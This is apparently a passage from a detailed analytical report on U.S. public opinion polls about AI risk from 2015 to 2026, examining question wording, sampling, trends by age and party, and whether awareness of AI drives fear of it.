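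The headline figures also depend on which answers the pollster adds together. Quinnipiac's 73% combines the 38% who were very concerned with the 35% who were somewhat concerned. In the *Politico* poll, 17% thought it almost certain that AI could destroy humanity, 20% called the risk significant and 26% called it moderate. Dropping the mildest answer from each total leaves 38% and 37%. The questions differ, so the similarity between these figures doesn't mean much, but in both polls a large minority seems to hold a strong view, and the total reaches a majority only when milder answers are included.

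News reports can make these mild answers sound strong. Landymore (2026) based the headline *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* on the *Politico* poll, which asked about risk. A person who calls a risk moderate may not be terrified, or even particularly bothered. The same article reports that 22% of respondents thought there was very little risk or none.

The polls also differ in how easily people can say they don't know. Only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion on human survival. YouGov includes a "not sure" option, and 18% chose it when asked in the spring how concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". Excluding them raises YouGov's share of concerned people from 45% to about 54%, which closes only a third of the gap with Quinnipiac's 73%.

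Events between spring and autumn might explain some of the remaining gap, but probably not all of it. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that by September 61% of liberals and 44% of conservatives were concerned. Even the figure for liberals was well below Quinnipiac's national figure for the same month. The other possible explanations are the question wording, the "not sure" option, the use of an interviewer or a form, and the use of a random sample or a volunteer panel.

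Polling voters instead of all adults probably matters less. In the campaign group Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025), 63% of adults and 66% of registered voters said AI could be dangerous. If the difference is about as small on questions about extinction, it can't explain much of a 46-point spread.

Timing is harder to rule out. The Argument finished its poll in June, three months before prominent AI developers called for a slowdown, and the other three polls came after that call. Some voters who thought extinction unlikely in June may have changed their minds by then. The share of Quinnipiac respondents expecting AI to do more harm than good barely changed, from 55% in March to 53% in September, which suggests that general opinion was fairly stable. But that question is about daily life, and people could become more worried about extinction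 without changing what they expect from AI day to day.

The four polls differ in wording, answer options, sample and date all at once, so nobody can say how many points each difference accounts for without a survey experiment that tests all four wordings. The closest available substitute is to compare different questions within one poll. International Business Times' *Most U.S. Voters Want Stricter AI Rules* (2026) reports that 62% of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll worried about AI getting out of control, but 84% considered AI a threat to American workers. Lange's *Three out of four Americans say AI firms not doing enough* (2026) reports that in an earlier poll by the same firm, 73% worried that companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, while only 39% thought AI was having a negative impact on society. Changing the question can therefore move the result by 20 or 30 points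 even when the people and the date stay the same. Wording and answer options seem to account for the largest part of the 46-point spread.

### What it means to be concerned about a possibility

A more basic objection to YouGov's question about the end of the human race is that it combines several questions. Rethink Priorities pointed out that people might answer based on how probable they think extinction is, how terrible it would be, or how anxious they feel about it. Nearly everyone thinks the end of humanity would be terrible, so even someone who puts the chance at one in a thousand and never thinks about it could reasonably answer "very concerned".

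In April 2023 Rethink Priorities asked about worry and likelihood separately. It recruited 2,523 Americans through Prolific, an online pool of paid participants, kept the 2,444 who finished the survey and passed attention checks, and adjusted the results to match the adult population. In YouGov's poll that month, 46% were very or somewhat concerned about AI ending the human race. Rethink Priorities instead asked how much people worried in their daily lives about AI's negative effects on themselves and society. It estimated that 72% worried only a little or not at all and fewer than 10% worried a lot or more.

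The estimates of likelihood were low too. About 9% thought it at least moderately likely that AI would cause human extinction within 10 years, and 22% within 50 years. YouGov set no time limit and found that 44% considered extinction very or somewhat likely. Some of its respondents may have been thinking of the distant future, but the answer scales also differed, so the time limit may not explain the whole gap between 22% and 44%.

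Rethink Priorities tested whether people were hiding their real views, perhaps for fear of seeming unhinged. It asked them to estimate how many other Americans thought extinction within 10 years was at least moderately likely, on the theory that people will attribute to others an opinion they are embarrassed to admit. The average guess was 18% and the median 13%, compared with the 9% who said they thought so themselves. People may have slightly understated their own belief or overestimated everyone else's, but neither explanation suggests a large amount of hidden fear.

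People who expected AI to do more harm than good were more likely to worry, and this association was stronger than the one between worry and expecting extinction. Rethink Priorities suggests that this is because losing a job is easier to imagine than human extinction. It also allows that the question about harm and good may capture all of a person's complaints about AI. If the first explanation is right, someone could accept the warnings about extinction and still worry more about losing their job, which would fit poorly with Musk's prediction.

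The survey doesn't prove that concern about extinction is superficial. Its question on daily worry covered all the negative effects of AI, not just extinction, so the 72% and YouGov's 46% measure different things. Rethink Priorities also had no figures for how much people worry about other issues, and perhaps most Americans worry only a little each day even about nuclear war. The survey dates from April 2023, so its levels can't be assumed to hold in 2026.

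There is a case for keeping the concern question. Concern about a small chance of an enormous loss is reasonable, and it leads people to buy fire insurance. The question is also useful for tracking change, since any confusion about its meaning should be roughly the same each time. YouGov (2023) used nearly identical wording that November. But the question is a poor measure of fear, and the share who are "very concerned" is probably a better guide to strong feeling than the total share concerned.

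Some of the concern is not specific to AI. In March 2026 YouGov asked how concerned people were that "a technology" would end the human race, and 41% were very or somewhat concerned. The figure for AI shortly afterward was 45%, a difference small enough to be chance. Some people asked about "a technology" must have thought of AI, and others of nuclear weapons, but many of those who tell YouGov they are concerned about AI might say the same about any powerful invention.

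### Volunteers who answer insincerely

Volunteers who answer insincerely, such as those who claim to be licensed to operate nuclear submarines, can also distort polls on serious subjects. Roser (2026) gives an example in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, an article for the research website Our World in Data. In one opt-in poll, 20% of respondents under 30 agreed that the Holocaust is a myth, but only 3% did when Pew asked its randomly recruited panel.

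Respondents who say yes to everything distort estimates of rare opinions the most. If a share *b* of respondents do this, and a share *p* of the others sincerely answer yes, the measured share is *b* + (1 − *b*)*p*. When *b* is 5%, a true figure of 3% becomes about 8%, while a true figure of 60% becomes 62%. To turn 3% into 20%, about 18% of the young volunteers would have had to say yes regardless of what they believed.

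In polls about AI, small groups with extreme views therefore deserve the most suspicion. *Politico*'s poll was online, and if Public First used volunteers, the figure of 17% who thought it almost certain that AI could destroy humanity is less reliable than the 63% who saw at least a moderate risk. Some pollsters try to limit the effect of careless respondents. AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters by a group that campaigns for AI regulation, gave less weight to people who failed attention checks. These checks don't catch people who read the questions and lie.

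The published margins of error, which assume random selection, are little help. *Politico*'s margin of 2.2 points for 2,064 people matches the formula for a simple random sample, with no allowance for weighting. YouGov's margin for 1,099 people is 3.8 points, rather than the 3.0 that formula would give, because YouGov allows for the precision lost through weighting. Part of the difference between the two margins therefore comes from how they were calculated.

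Quinnipiac, which dials random telephone numbers, found more concern about human survival than YouGov did with its opt-in panel. Opt-in panels therefore don't explain why so many Americans appear worried.

### Leading questions

Groups that campaign on AI also commission polls, and their questions sometimes lead respondents toward an answer. Demand Progress asked whether AI could be dangerous in the next few years, "for instance by developing biological, chemical, radioactive and/or nuclear weapons or blackmailing users". It is hard to say no after hearing that list, but 17% did, and another 20% were unsure. Because the question gave people frightening examples to respond to, the result can't show how many had such dangers in mind beforehand.

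Adding a condition to a question can also raise the measured level of fear. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported that half of Americans thought advanced AI very likely to cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". Most people would expect harm from an airliner or a hospital without proper safeguards. A respondent can agree just because she thinks safeguards matter, even if she believes that companies will provide them.

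Pollsters with no cause to promote can also ask leading questions. In January 2023 Monmouth University described AI as "computers that can think for themselves" and found that 9% of Americans expected more good than harm from it. Three months later Rethink Priorities asked a similar question and estimated that 48% did. Rethink Priorities suspected that Monmouth's description made people imagine something hostile. Rethink Priorities had also offered more gradations of good and harm, and Monmouth had polled only 805 people, so the description may not explain the whole difference. But 39 points is far too large a difference to come from sampling error alone.

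A slanted question sometimes makes little difference. In April 2023, after technology leaders had signed an open letter asking for a pause on some AI development, YouGov tested three versions of a question about the pause. Each version found support between 58% and 61%, even though one included an argument against the pause. Rethink Priorities used what it considered a more neutral wording and found 51% in favour and 25% opposed. The bias in a question is therefore hard to judge just by reading it, and campaigners' polls may be less misleading than they look. They are safest to use when an independent pollster has found something similar.

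### Opinions formed on the spot

Some results are unstable, which may mean that respondents are making up their minds as they answer. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that polls on a subject this new might collect "pseudo-opinions", answers that people give because someone asked. Such answers can be sincere, but they don't reflect a view the person already held, so a different description of AI or a different preceding question can easily change them.

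By 2026 this was a weaker objection to polls about AI in general, because most people had something to base an opinion on. The University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center found early that year that 78% of Americans had heard at least a moderate amount about AI, and 67% had used it at least a few times in the past month. The objection is stronger for questions about extinction, which nobody has experienced. In YouGov's spring poll, 8% were unsure how AI would affect society, and 18% were unsure how concerned to be about the end of the human race. Others may have been just as unsure but picked an answer anyway. Only 6% of the voters The Argument polled named AI among their top two issues, so many of those who said extinction was likely may not have given it much thought.

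### Surveys that agree on the direction

Max Roser's article gives strong evidence that pollsters can't get whatever result they want on AI. He collected five American surveys from 2026 that used random selection and asked different questions, and in each one more people were negative about AI than positive. Quinnipiac telephoned 1,397 adults in March. The other four used panels recruited at random, mostly by post: Gallup with Bentley University (3,270 adults in May), Pew (3,488 in June), Annenberg (1,320 in June and July), and Ipsos for ABC News and *The Washington Post* (2,545 in October).

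All five samples were random, so the result can't have come from volunteers who take surveys for rewards. It also can't have come from one unusual question, because the pollsters asked different questions about feelings, harm and effects on society. Strong views leaned the same way. In the Ipsos survey, 17% called AI "extremely bad" for society and 2% called it "extremely good".

The surveys' results differ much more on how negative Americans are. Negative answers outnumbered positive ones by almost six to one in Pew's survey, but by 55% to 34%, or about 1.6 to one, in Quinnipiac's March poll. The most likely reason is that Pew offers a middle answer, which 37% chose, while Quinnipiac makes people choose between good and harm. People can therefore cite Pew as evidence that the public has turned against AI, or Quinnipiac as evidence that it is divided.

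Roser's comparison is also about negative views, and none of the results he compares measures fear. He does cite Quinnipiac's survival question, and he takes its 73% to mean that most Americans "believe there is a risk" to humanity's survival. That is a fair reading if the risk can be small, but it is a much weaker claim than that most Americans are extremely afraid. The one direct measure of fear in YouGov's poll was 23%.

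For Musk's prediction, the exact level of fear in any year may matter less than whether people's answers change as they become more aware of AI. Pollsters can avoid most of these problems by asking the same question in the same way each time. Pew treats its results as a single trend, but its wording has changed slightly. In 2021 it introduced the question with a short definition and referred to "artificial intelligence computer programs", which may have sounded less threatening than the "artificial intelligence" it asks about now.

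## Repeated American surveys, 2015 to 2026

Few pollsters have asked Americans the same question about AI for more than a few years. Most surveys capture a single moment, as Our World in Data points out. The longest series on danger to humanity has only two readings, eight years apart, and the best annual series began in 2021. They still allow a simple test of whether worry rose as more people heard about AI, as Musk predicted.

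### Opinion in 2015 and 2018

In the spring of 2015, two years before Musk spoke to the governors, Monmouth University telephoned 1,005 adults. Of these, 70% had heard the term "artificial intelligence", but only 12% had heard a lot about recent developments in the field. Yet 44% were very or somewhat worried that intelligent machines could eventually threaten the existence of the human race. Many people were therefore worried about AI before most knew much about it.

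Monmouth University (2023) repeated the questions with 805 adults in late January 2023:

| Answer | 2015 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Have heard a lot about recent developments in AI | 12% | 35% |
| Have heard nothing about them | 35% | 13% |
| Very or somewhat worried about a threat to human existence | 44% | 55% |
| Very worried about this threat | 16% | 25% |
| AI would do society more harm than good | 42% | 41% |
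| Thinking machines would hurt jobs and the economy | 72% | 73% |
| Thinking machines would hurt the quality of life | 54% | 56% |

The 11-point rise in worry about human existence is too large to be chance. Monmouth's margins of error were 3.1 points in 2015 and 5.7 in 2023, and the margin on the change is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 6.5 points. The 2015 margin was not adjusted for weighting. An adjustment similar to the one in 2023 would raise the margin on the change to about 7.7 points, still well below the rise.

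The other answers hardly changed between 2015 and 2023. Expectations of harm have been steady for much longer. When the firm Cambridge Reports asked the same question in 1987, 39% expected more harm than good. The share of Americans who had heard a lot about AI nearly tripled from 2015 to 2023. Over that period, Americans became more worried about human survival but not more pessimistic about jobs, society or their quality of life.

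Monmouth's figures suggest that hearing more about AI did not cause the extra worry in any simple way. In 2015, 44% of people who had heard a lot about AI were worried that it could threaten human existence, compared with 42% of those who had heard a little and 47% of those who had heard nothing. If each group had kept its 2015 level of worry and only the groups' sizes had changed, to those of 2023, the national figure would have been about 43% (0.35 × 44 + 0.52 × 42 + 0.13 × 47). It was actually 55%, so worry must have risen among people with similar levels of awareness. In 2023, too, people who paid a lot of attention to AI news were about as worried as those who paid little or none.

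Awareness may still have played a part. People who said in 2023 that they had heard "a lot" had probably heard more than people who gave that answer in 2015, and had heard different things. Two polls alone can't show when between them the worry rose. The second poll came two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT but before that spring's open letter calling for a pause in AI development, so the letter can't have caused the rise.

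In June 2018, Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe asked about advanced AI in more detail, surveying 2,000 adults through YouGov for the Center for the Governance of AI, then part of the University of Oxford. After reading a short explanation of AI, 41% supported developing it and 22% opposed it. But 82% thought robots or AI should be carefully managed, which suggests that many supporters also saw some danger.

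*High-level machine intelligence*, a chapter from the Center for the Governance of AI, covers machines that could do almost every economically relevant task better than the median human does today. Support for developing these machines was weaker, at 31%, with 27% opposed. Asked about their long-run effect on humanity, 34% of respondents expected harm, 26% expected good and 18% didn't know. The 34% included the 12% of respondents who chose "extremely bad", an answer that mentioned possible human extinction. This question comes closest to measuring belief in catastrophe around the time of Musk's speech, though it was about expectations rather than fear.

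The median respondent put the chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2028 at 54%. The public's combined forecasts implied an even chance by 2026, whereas AI researchers surveyed in 2016 had given an even chance by 2061 for a somewhat stricter definition. Zhang and Dafoe had found similarly early forecasts in a pilot survey on 13 and 14 July 2017, the two days before Musk spoke in Providence. Many respondents had probably never thought about the question before, so their percentages may not mean much. But if people meant what they said, they expected powerful AI within about a decade and mostly did not expect it to be a disaster. This fits poorly with the idea that they were calm because they didn't know powerful AI was coming.

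Opinion stayed mildly favourable for some years. *Support for AI Development* (2024) describes a weekly survey from 2020 through 2022 in which Americans answered a question like Zhang and Dafoe's. In 82 weeks, the average answer never fell below the midpoint between opposing and supporting AI development.

### The jump in 2023 and the years after it

Three organisations have repeated a question often enough to show how opinion changed after ChatGPT appeared. Pew Research Center asks whether people are more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), based on surveys with Bentley University, reports whether people think AI does more harm than good. YouGov began asking in April 2023 how concerned people were that AI would cause the end of the human race. MarketingProfs, a website for marketers, published YouGov's result for late 2024. YouGov (2025)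 gives two results from 2025, and the latest national figure is from YouGov's spring 2026 poll.

Two of these organisations have also measured awareness of AI. Pew Research Center's *How Americans View AI and Its Impact on People and Society* tracks the share of Americans who have heard or read a lot about it, and Gallup asks people to rate their own knowledge of it.

| Series | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
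|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center: more concerned than excited | 37% | 38% | 52% | 51% | 50% | 52% |
| Pew Research Center: more excited than concerned | 18% | 15% | 10% | 11% | 10% | 9% |
| YouGov: concerned that AI will end the human race | – | – | 46% | 36% | 37% in March, 43% in June | 45% |
| Gallup: AI does more harm than good | – | – | 40% | – | 31% | 39% |
| Pew Research Center: have heard a lot about AI | – | 26% | – | 40% | 47% | – |
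| Gallup: somewhat or extremely knowledgeable about AI | – | – | – | 64% | – | 70% |

Pew's measure of concern rose by 14 points between December 2022 and the start of August 2023, and has stayed within 2 points of the 2023 figure since. Most of the increase came from the middle answer, "equally concerned and excited", which fell from 46% to 36%. The change of wording after 2021 can't explain the rise, because Pew was already using the new wording in December 2022. The new wording could have hidden a small change in concern between the first two surveys, but not one close to 14 points.

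In the YouGov series, by contrast, concern that AI could end the human race fell by 10 points between April 2023 and late 2024, stayed low until March 2025, and had nearly returned to its first level by spring 2026. The initial 46% was probably not a chance result, because YouGov got it twice that month, first from 20,810 adults who had just answered questions about machines overtaking human intelligence and about the proposed pause, and then from 1,000 adult citizens who had not yet answered either. The later polls each had about 1,100 respondents. Concern rose from 37% in March 2025 to 43% in June. The margin of error for June was about 4 points, and if March's was similar, the margin on the change is about 5.7 points, just under the 6-point rise. This calculation is rough because the panel is made up of volunteers.

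In Gallup's surveys, the share of Americans who expect harm from AI also fell noticeably after 2023, then rose to within a point of its 2023 level by 2026. Comparing only those two years would miss the fall and rise in between. Gallup says attitudes improved from 2023 to 2025, but that the improvement then lost momentum.

Responses to other questions also suggest a second rise in 2025 and 2026. The share of YouGov's respondents who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025. Quinnipiac University found that the share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. Part of that increase probably came from people making up their minds, because the share with no opinion fell by 7 points and the share expecting more good fell by only 4.

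Pew's measure may have missed this second rise because it can't show a worried person becoming more worried. It also had little room to show a further fall in excitement once only about 10% of people were more excited than concerned. The 37% who choose the middle answer could still change their answer, but so far they have not.

### Pew's rise from 50% to 52%

Pew's latest change, from 50% in June 2025 to 52% in June 2026, is small enough to be chance. Pew Research Center's *American Trends Panel Wave 195* (2026) surveyed 3,488 people and has a published margin of error of 1.8 points, slightly more than the 1.7 for a simple random sample of that size. Pew Research Center (2025) surveyed 5,023 people, which would give a margin of 1.4 points for a simple random sample, or about 1.5 with the same allowance for weighting. The margin on the change is therefore √(1.8² + 1.5²), or about 2.3 points,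 which is more than the observed 2.

The 2-point rise is close to the 2.3-point margin, though. Pew rounds its percentages, so the unrounded rise could be between just over 1 point and just under 3. If many of the same panel members answered in both years, the margin on the change would be somewhat narrower than 2.3. Even if real, a 2-point rise would be small compared with the 14-point rise in 2023, and would only return concern to its 2023 level.

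### Whether worry followed awareness

Americans' awareness of AI kept rising, but their concern did not always rise with it. Between 2022 and 2024, the share who had heard a lot about AI rose by 14 points and Pew's measure of concern rose by 13. On their own, these increases would seem to support Musk's prediction. Over the following year, however, awareness rose by another 7 points and concern did not rise. Concern about the end of the human race and Gallup's measure of expected harm both fell while awareness was growing.

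Stevens Institute of Technology's *TechPulse Report* (2023) compared a poll from that year with one from 2021. Americans had become significantly more wary of AI's effect on everyday life, but they reported no more knowledge of AI and no more daily contact with it. Though self-rated knowledge is a poor measure of actual knowledge, because people who learn more about a subject may also realise how much they don't know, those who became wary did not seem to feel that they had learned anything.

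Research!America, a group that campaigns for medical research, draws the opposite conclusion in *As AI Becomes Mainstream, Public Opinion Shifts* (2026). Its survey asks people to choose between the statement that AI has "tremendous potential" to improve their lives and the statement that it presents significant risks to their quality of life "through potential job loss, loss of privacy, or abuse of data". The share choosing risk rose from about 33% in 2020 to 49% in 2026, while the share choosing benefit fell from about 52% to 43%. The group says people are deciding AI is more of a risk as they become better informed, which is close to what Musk predicted.

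The survey question doesn't measure how well informed anyone is, so the explanation is a guess. The timing is also uncertain. Research!America's text and chart date the first survey to 2020, but the chart's source note gives August 2023. If the note is right, the whole increase came after the year in which Pew's measure jumped, and the series would be evidence of a steady rise rather than a single jump. The statement about risks names jobs, privacy and data, so someone could choose it without having heard any argument about losing control of AI.

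Greater fear among people who were already worried could support Musk's prediction even if their number had not grown. YouGov's scale measures degrees of concern, and it showed no such increase up to mid-2025. In its larger poll of April 2023, 19% were very concerned that AI would end the human race, compared with 16% in June 2025. Monmouth did find more people who were very worried, but its second poll took place before YouGov's series began.

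A better defence of Musk's prediction is that these surveys all measure awareness of AI, not awareness of its risks. None of them tracks how many people know the argument that AI could escape human control, so they cannot rule out that people who learned it became afraid. They are strong evidence against the claim that hearing about AI is enough to make people afraid. If Musk meant only that some people would become more concerned as awareness spread, he was right about the change since 2021, although most of that change happened in eight months.

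### Jobs, misuse and autonomous AI

Job loss is the most widespread worry about AI, and more people now expect it. In Pew's 2026 survey, 71% expected AI to mean fewer jobs in the United States over the next 20 years, up from 64% in 2024. Gallup asked about the next 10 years and found 79%, up from 73% in 2025. The shorter period should make Gallup's figure lower, so the difference probably comes from the wording or the answer options. Pew, for example, lets people say they are not sure, and 14% did. Quinnipiac's figure rose fastest, from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. YouGov (2026) found 63% in February 2026, with no significant change since September 2025.

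Much of this pessimism is older than chatbots. Monmouth's 72% in 2015 was as high as Pew's figure in 2026, although Monmouth asked about "machines with the ability to think for themselves", which few people thought existed. Americans seem to have long believed that thinking machines would destroy jobs, and more of them now apply this belief to existing AI.

People worry much less about their own jobs, and those who expect trouble mainly for others have less reason to feel afraid. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 30% of employed people were concerned that AI might make their jobs obsolete. This was up from 21% a year earlier, but less than half the share who expected fewer jobs for people in general. YouGov has found no rise on a similar question. In four polls from July 2023 to June 2025, 34% or 35% of workers were concerned about losing their job or some of their hours. The University of Wisconsin–Madison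 survey of October 2025 found a comparable gap, with 48.6% seeing AI as very or extremely risky for society but only 34.7% seeing it as that risky for the average American.

Chapman University asks about fear directly, but it hasn't asked about AI and jobs in the same way for long enough to show a trend. In *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 10* (2024), 46.8% of respondents were afraid or very afraid of AI replacing people in the workforce. In *The Chapman Survey of American Fears, Wave 11* (2025), the figure was 49.2%, a difference that chance alone could produce between two polls of 1,000 people. Chapman doesn't treat the two figures as a trend either. Its *Survey of American Fears Wave 10 (2024) and Wave 11 (2025) Compared* (2025) gives no change for this item, though it reports that fear of being unemployed rose from 30.1% to 44.6%. People became much more afraid of losing work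 that year, but apparently not much more afraid of losing it to AI.

The Chapman figure is the best evidence in these surveys that AI arouses fear and not just concern. It is more than twice the 23% who told YouGov that advances in AI made them feel scared, perhaps because Chapman names a specific harm. But about as many people feared air pollution (48.3%), and far more feared corrupt government officials (69.1%), so the fear is hard to describe as extreme. The figure also measures fear of unemployment, while Musk was talking about a danger to civilisation when he made his prediction.

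Apart from unemployment, Americans mostly worry about what people will do with AI. In September 2026, Quinnipiac University found that human misuse of AI concerned more people than autonomous AI agents did, by 52% to 33%. This pattern seems to go back to 2018, when Zhang and Dafoe's respondents gave the highest ratings for likelihood and importance to AI-assisted surveillance, fake and harmful content online, cyber attacks and data privacy. Most of these involve a person, company or government misusing AI that works as instructed.

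People are also more concerned about familiar harms than about human extinction. In YouGov's poll of June 2025, 63% were very concerned about the spread of misleading video and audio made with AI, 50% about people becoming more dependent on technology, and 49% about a loss of human creativity and drive. Only 16% were very concerned about the end of the human race. The first three figures had each risen by about 5 points since March, so much of the increase in concern was about harms other than the one Musk warned of.

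### Younger and older adults

Pew's flat national average since 2023 conceals large changes among different age groups. These are the shares who were more concerned than excited:

| Age | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–29 | 31% | 29% | 42% | 39% | 47% | 55% |
| 30–49 | 34% | 34% | 48% | 47% | 48% | 51% |
| 50–64 | 41% | 43% | 59% | 56% | 52% | 47% |
| 65 and over | 43% | 45% | 61% | 59% | 56% | 59% |

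Concern rose by 13 to 16 points in all four age groups in 2023. Since then, it has risen by 13 points among adults under 30 and fallen by 12 among those aged 50 to 64. Pew highlights the rise among the young but not the fall, which is nearly as large and offsets much of the rise in the national average. Margins of error are wider for age groups than for the whole sample. For a group of 600 people, the simple formula gives a margin of 4 points for one survey and nearly 6 for the change between two, and both changes since 2023 are about twice that size.

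Some of the change among people under 30 comes from turnover in the group. People aged 18 to 22 in 2026 were too young for Pew's first survey, and people who were 25 or older then have since left the group, so the rise from 31% to 55% does not mean that a quarter of the same young people changed their minds. But turnover cannot explain much of the jump from 47% to 55%, which happened in one year.

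Gallup found the same trend with a different question. The share of adults under 30 who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 30% in 2023 to 27% in 2024, then rose to 36% in 2025 and 47% in 2026. The last increase was the largest for any age group.

In these surveys, the results for young adults best support Musk's prediction, because their awareness and concern both rose more than those of people aged 65 and over. The share of young adults who had heard a lot about AI rose by 29 points between 2022 and 2025, to 62%, and their concern rose by 18 points over roughly the same period. Among people aged 65 and over, awareness rose by 13 points and concern by 11.

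Other comparisons between age groups count against the idea that awareness makes people afraid. People aged 65 and over remain the most concerned, although only 32% of them have heard a lot about AI. Awareness has risen among older Americans in general, yet those aged 50 to 64 have become less concerned since 2023. Between Monmouth's two polls, the share of people aged 18 to 34 who had heard a lot rose from 12% to 45%, the largest increase of any age group, but the share worried about AI's threat to human existence rose by only 4 points. That share rose by 12 points among people aged 35 to 54 and among those 55 and older. Monmouth's age groups were small, so these differences are uncertain, but they don't suggest that awareness had frightened the young by the start of 2023.

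Worry about jobs is a more likely explanation for the recent rise in concern about AI among the young. Between 2024 and 2026, the share of under-30s who expected AI to reduce jobs rose from 61% to 73% in Pew's surveys, and Gallup recorded a rise from 62% to 75% between 2025 and 2026. In Pew's surveys, job pessimism rose by only 3 points among people aged 50 to 64, whose general concern about AI was falling. The similar age pattern in the two trends doesn't prove that one caused the other. Still, young people looking for their first jobs have an obvious reason to worry about AI, whether or not they have heard any warnings.

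The change is also smaller on other questions. In March 2026, Quinnipiac found that 35% of Generation Z (born from 1997 onward) were very concerned about AI, compared with 39% of baby boomers (born from 1946 to 1964). But Generation Z was more pessimistic about jobs, with 81% expecting fewer opportunities, compared with 66% of boomers. Pessimism about AI's effects seems to be different from being very worried about it.

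Two surveys from 2023 disagree about which age group worries most about extinction from AI. In January, Monmouth found that 46% of people aged 18 to 34 were worried about a threat to human existence, compared with 61% of those 55 and older. Three months later, YouGov found that 60% of adults under 30 were concerned about AI ending the human race, compared with 30% of those 65 and over. The difference in sampling is a more likely cause than that spring's open letter, which may have alarmed younger people but is unlikely to have reassured older ones. Monmouth used random selection and live interviewers, while YouGov used its opt-in panel, where insincere answers are more common among the young. YouGov also found age gaps about as large for asteroid impacts and alien invasions, which suggests that some of its younger respondents were saying yes regardless of the question. Claims about which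 generation is most afraid of extinction are therefore unreliable unless they are based on random samples.

### Democrats and Republicans

Worry about AI differed little by party for most of this period. In 2018, Zhang and Dafoe found no statistically significant difference between Republicans and Democrats in support for high-level machine intelligence. As late as June 2025, 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI, according to Pew Research Center (2025).

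By 2026 Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans. In March, Quinnipiac found that 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about it. The shares who were at least somewhat concerned were 89% and 78%, so the parties differed mainly in how strong their concern was. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reported that in September 53% of Democrats called the risks of AI very serious, compared with 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans.

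These polls used different questions from Pew's, so the date of the change is uncertain. Democrats may already have held their worries more strongly in 2025, even though the parties were level on Pew's question. YouGov's question about the end of the human race allows a better comparison, though YouGov reports the results by ideology, not party. Between 2023 and September 2026, it found that concern rose from 42% to 61% among liberals but hardly changed among conservatives (45% to 44%).

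Differences in awareness explain very little of the party gap in concern. In Quinnipiac's March poll, 49% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans said they knew a great deal or a good amount about AI, and people who claimed more knowledge were more often very concerned. But if concern depended only on claimed knowledge, about 38% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans would have been very concerned, whereas the actual gap was 21 points.

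Kahan's theory that people judge risks in ways that suit their group's values fits this pattern better than Musk's prediction does. Conservatives lived through the same three years of news about AI as liberals, but their concern about extinction did not grow. People may also be following their party's leaders, or reacting to whichever party is in office, rather than judging the risks of AI for themselves. In a YouGov survey of February and March 2026, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned that "a technology" of any kind would end the human race, so part of the gap may not be about AI.

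## Comparing people and countries with more and less awareness

Another way to test Musk's prediction is to compare people and countries with different levels of awareness. If he was right, people who have heard the most about AI should be more worried than those who have heard little, and so should people in countries where AI is better known. Neither pattern appears consistently.

### People who have heard a lot about AI

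The jump in American concern in 2023 is a good place to look, because awareness was rising at the same time. Pew Research Center's *Growing public concern about the role of artificial intelligence in daily life* divides respondents by how much they had heard about AI and gives the share of each group who were more concerned than excited:

| Had heard about AI | December 2022 | August 2023 | Change |
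|---|---|---|---|
| A lot | 31% | 47% | +16 points |
| A little | 39% | 58% | +19 points |

Concern grew slightly more slowly among people who had heard a lot, and they remained the less concerned group. But the share of them who were mainly excited fell from 23% to 15%.

The group who had heard a lot also grew, from 26% of the public to 33%, so newcomers may explain some of its rise in concern, but they can't be the main explanation. If nobody left the group, newcomers made up about a fifth of it by August. Even if 58% of them were concerned, the same share as among people who had heard only a little, concern among the longer-standing members must have risen from 31% to about 44%. So something in those eight months worried people whether or not they had been following AI closely.

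YouGov found a different pattern in late 2024, when it asked adults whether they were concerned that AI would end the human race. Overall, 36% were concerned, compared with 49% of those who said they knew "a great deal" about AI. Only 12% of the 1,110 respondents claimed that much knowledge, so the 49% comes from about 130 people. Its margin of error is at least 8 points, and closer to 12 with YouGov's allowance for weighting. Among everyone else, about 34% were concerned, and the 15-point gap is only slightly larger than chance could easily produce.

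A few insincere volunteers could also have created the gap. Suppose 33 respondents, or 3% of the sample, claimed great knowledge and great concern without meaning either. Without them, the knowledgeable group would have about 100 members, and 32 of them would be concerned, a slightly smaller share than among everyone else. There is no direct sign that this happened, and Quinnipiac University (2025) also found 12% claiming to know a great deal in its public poll that April. Quinnipiac's March 2026 poll also found strong concern more common among people who claimed more knowledge.

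People who say they have *heard* a lot about AI are as worried as others or less so, while people who say they *know* a lot seem to be more worried. In its polls, Monmouth asked about a threat to human existence but measured awareness by what people had heard, and found almost no difference between people who had heard more and less. This suggests that the measure of awareness matters more than whether the question is about everyday concern or extinction. Rating your own knowledge highly takes some confidence, and confident people may give stronger answers to every question.

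### Users, graduates and the young

Using AI is a more concrete kind of awareness than having heard of it, and regular users worry less. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, had YouGov survey 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over in November and December 2025 (Anthropic, 2026). Among people who used AI at work every day, 54% were worried about AI causing job losses, compared with 70% of those who did not use it at all. Similarly, 46% of the daily users and 62% of the non-users worried that people would become dependent on AI and lose the ability to think for themselves. Anthropic counted everyone who was at least "somewhat worried", so these gaps could mostly reflect differences in mild worry.

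Anthropic suggests that using AI may teach people skills that make their jobs feel safer, or show them how limited it is. Its own figures also support another explanation. As with nanotechnology, people may be enthusiastic about AI before they become familiar with it. About 6% of respondents used AI daily both at work and at home, and they worried less than the public about every harm on the list. Nearly two-thirds of them said they take up new technology early, compared with 30% of the public. Anthropic accepts that this outlook probably explains why they worried less.

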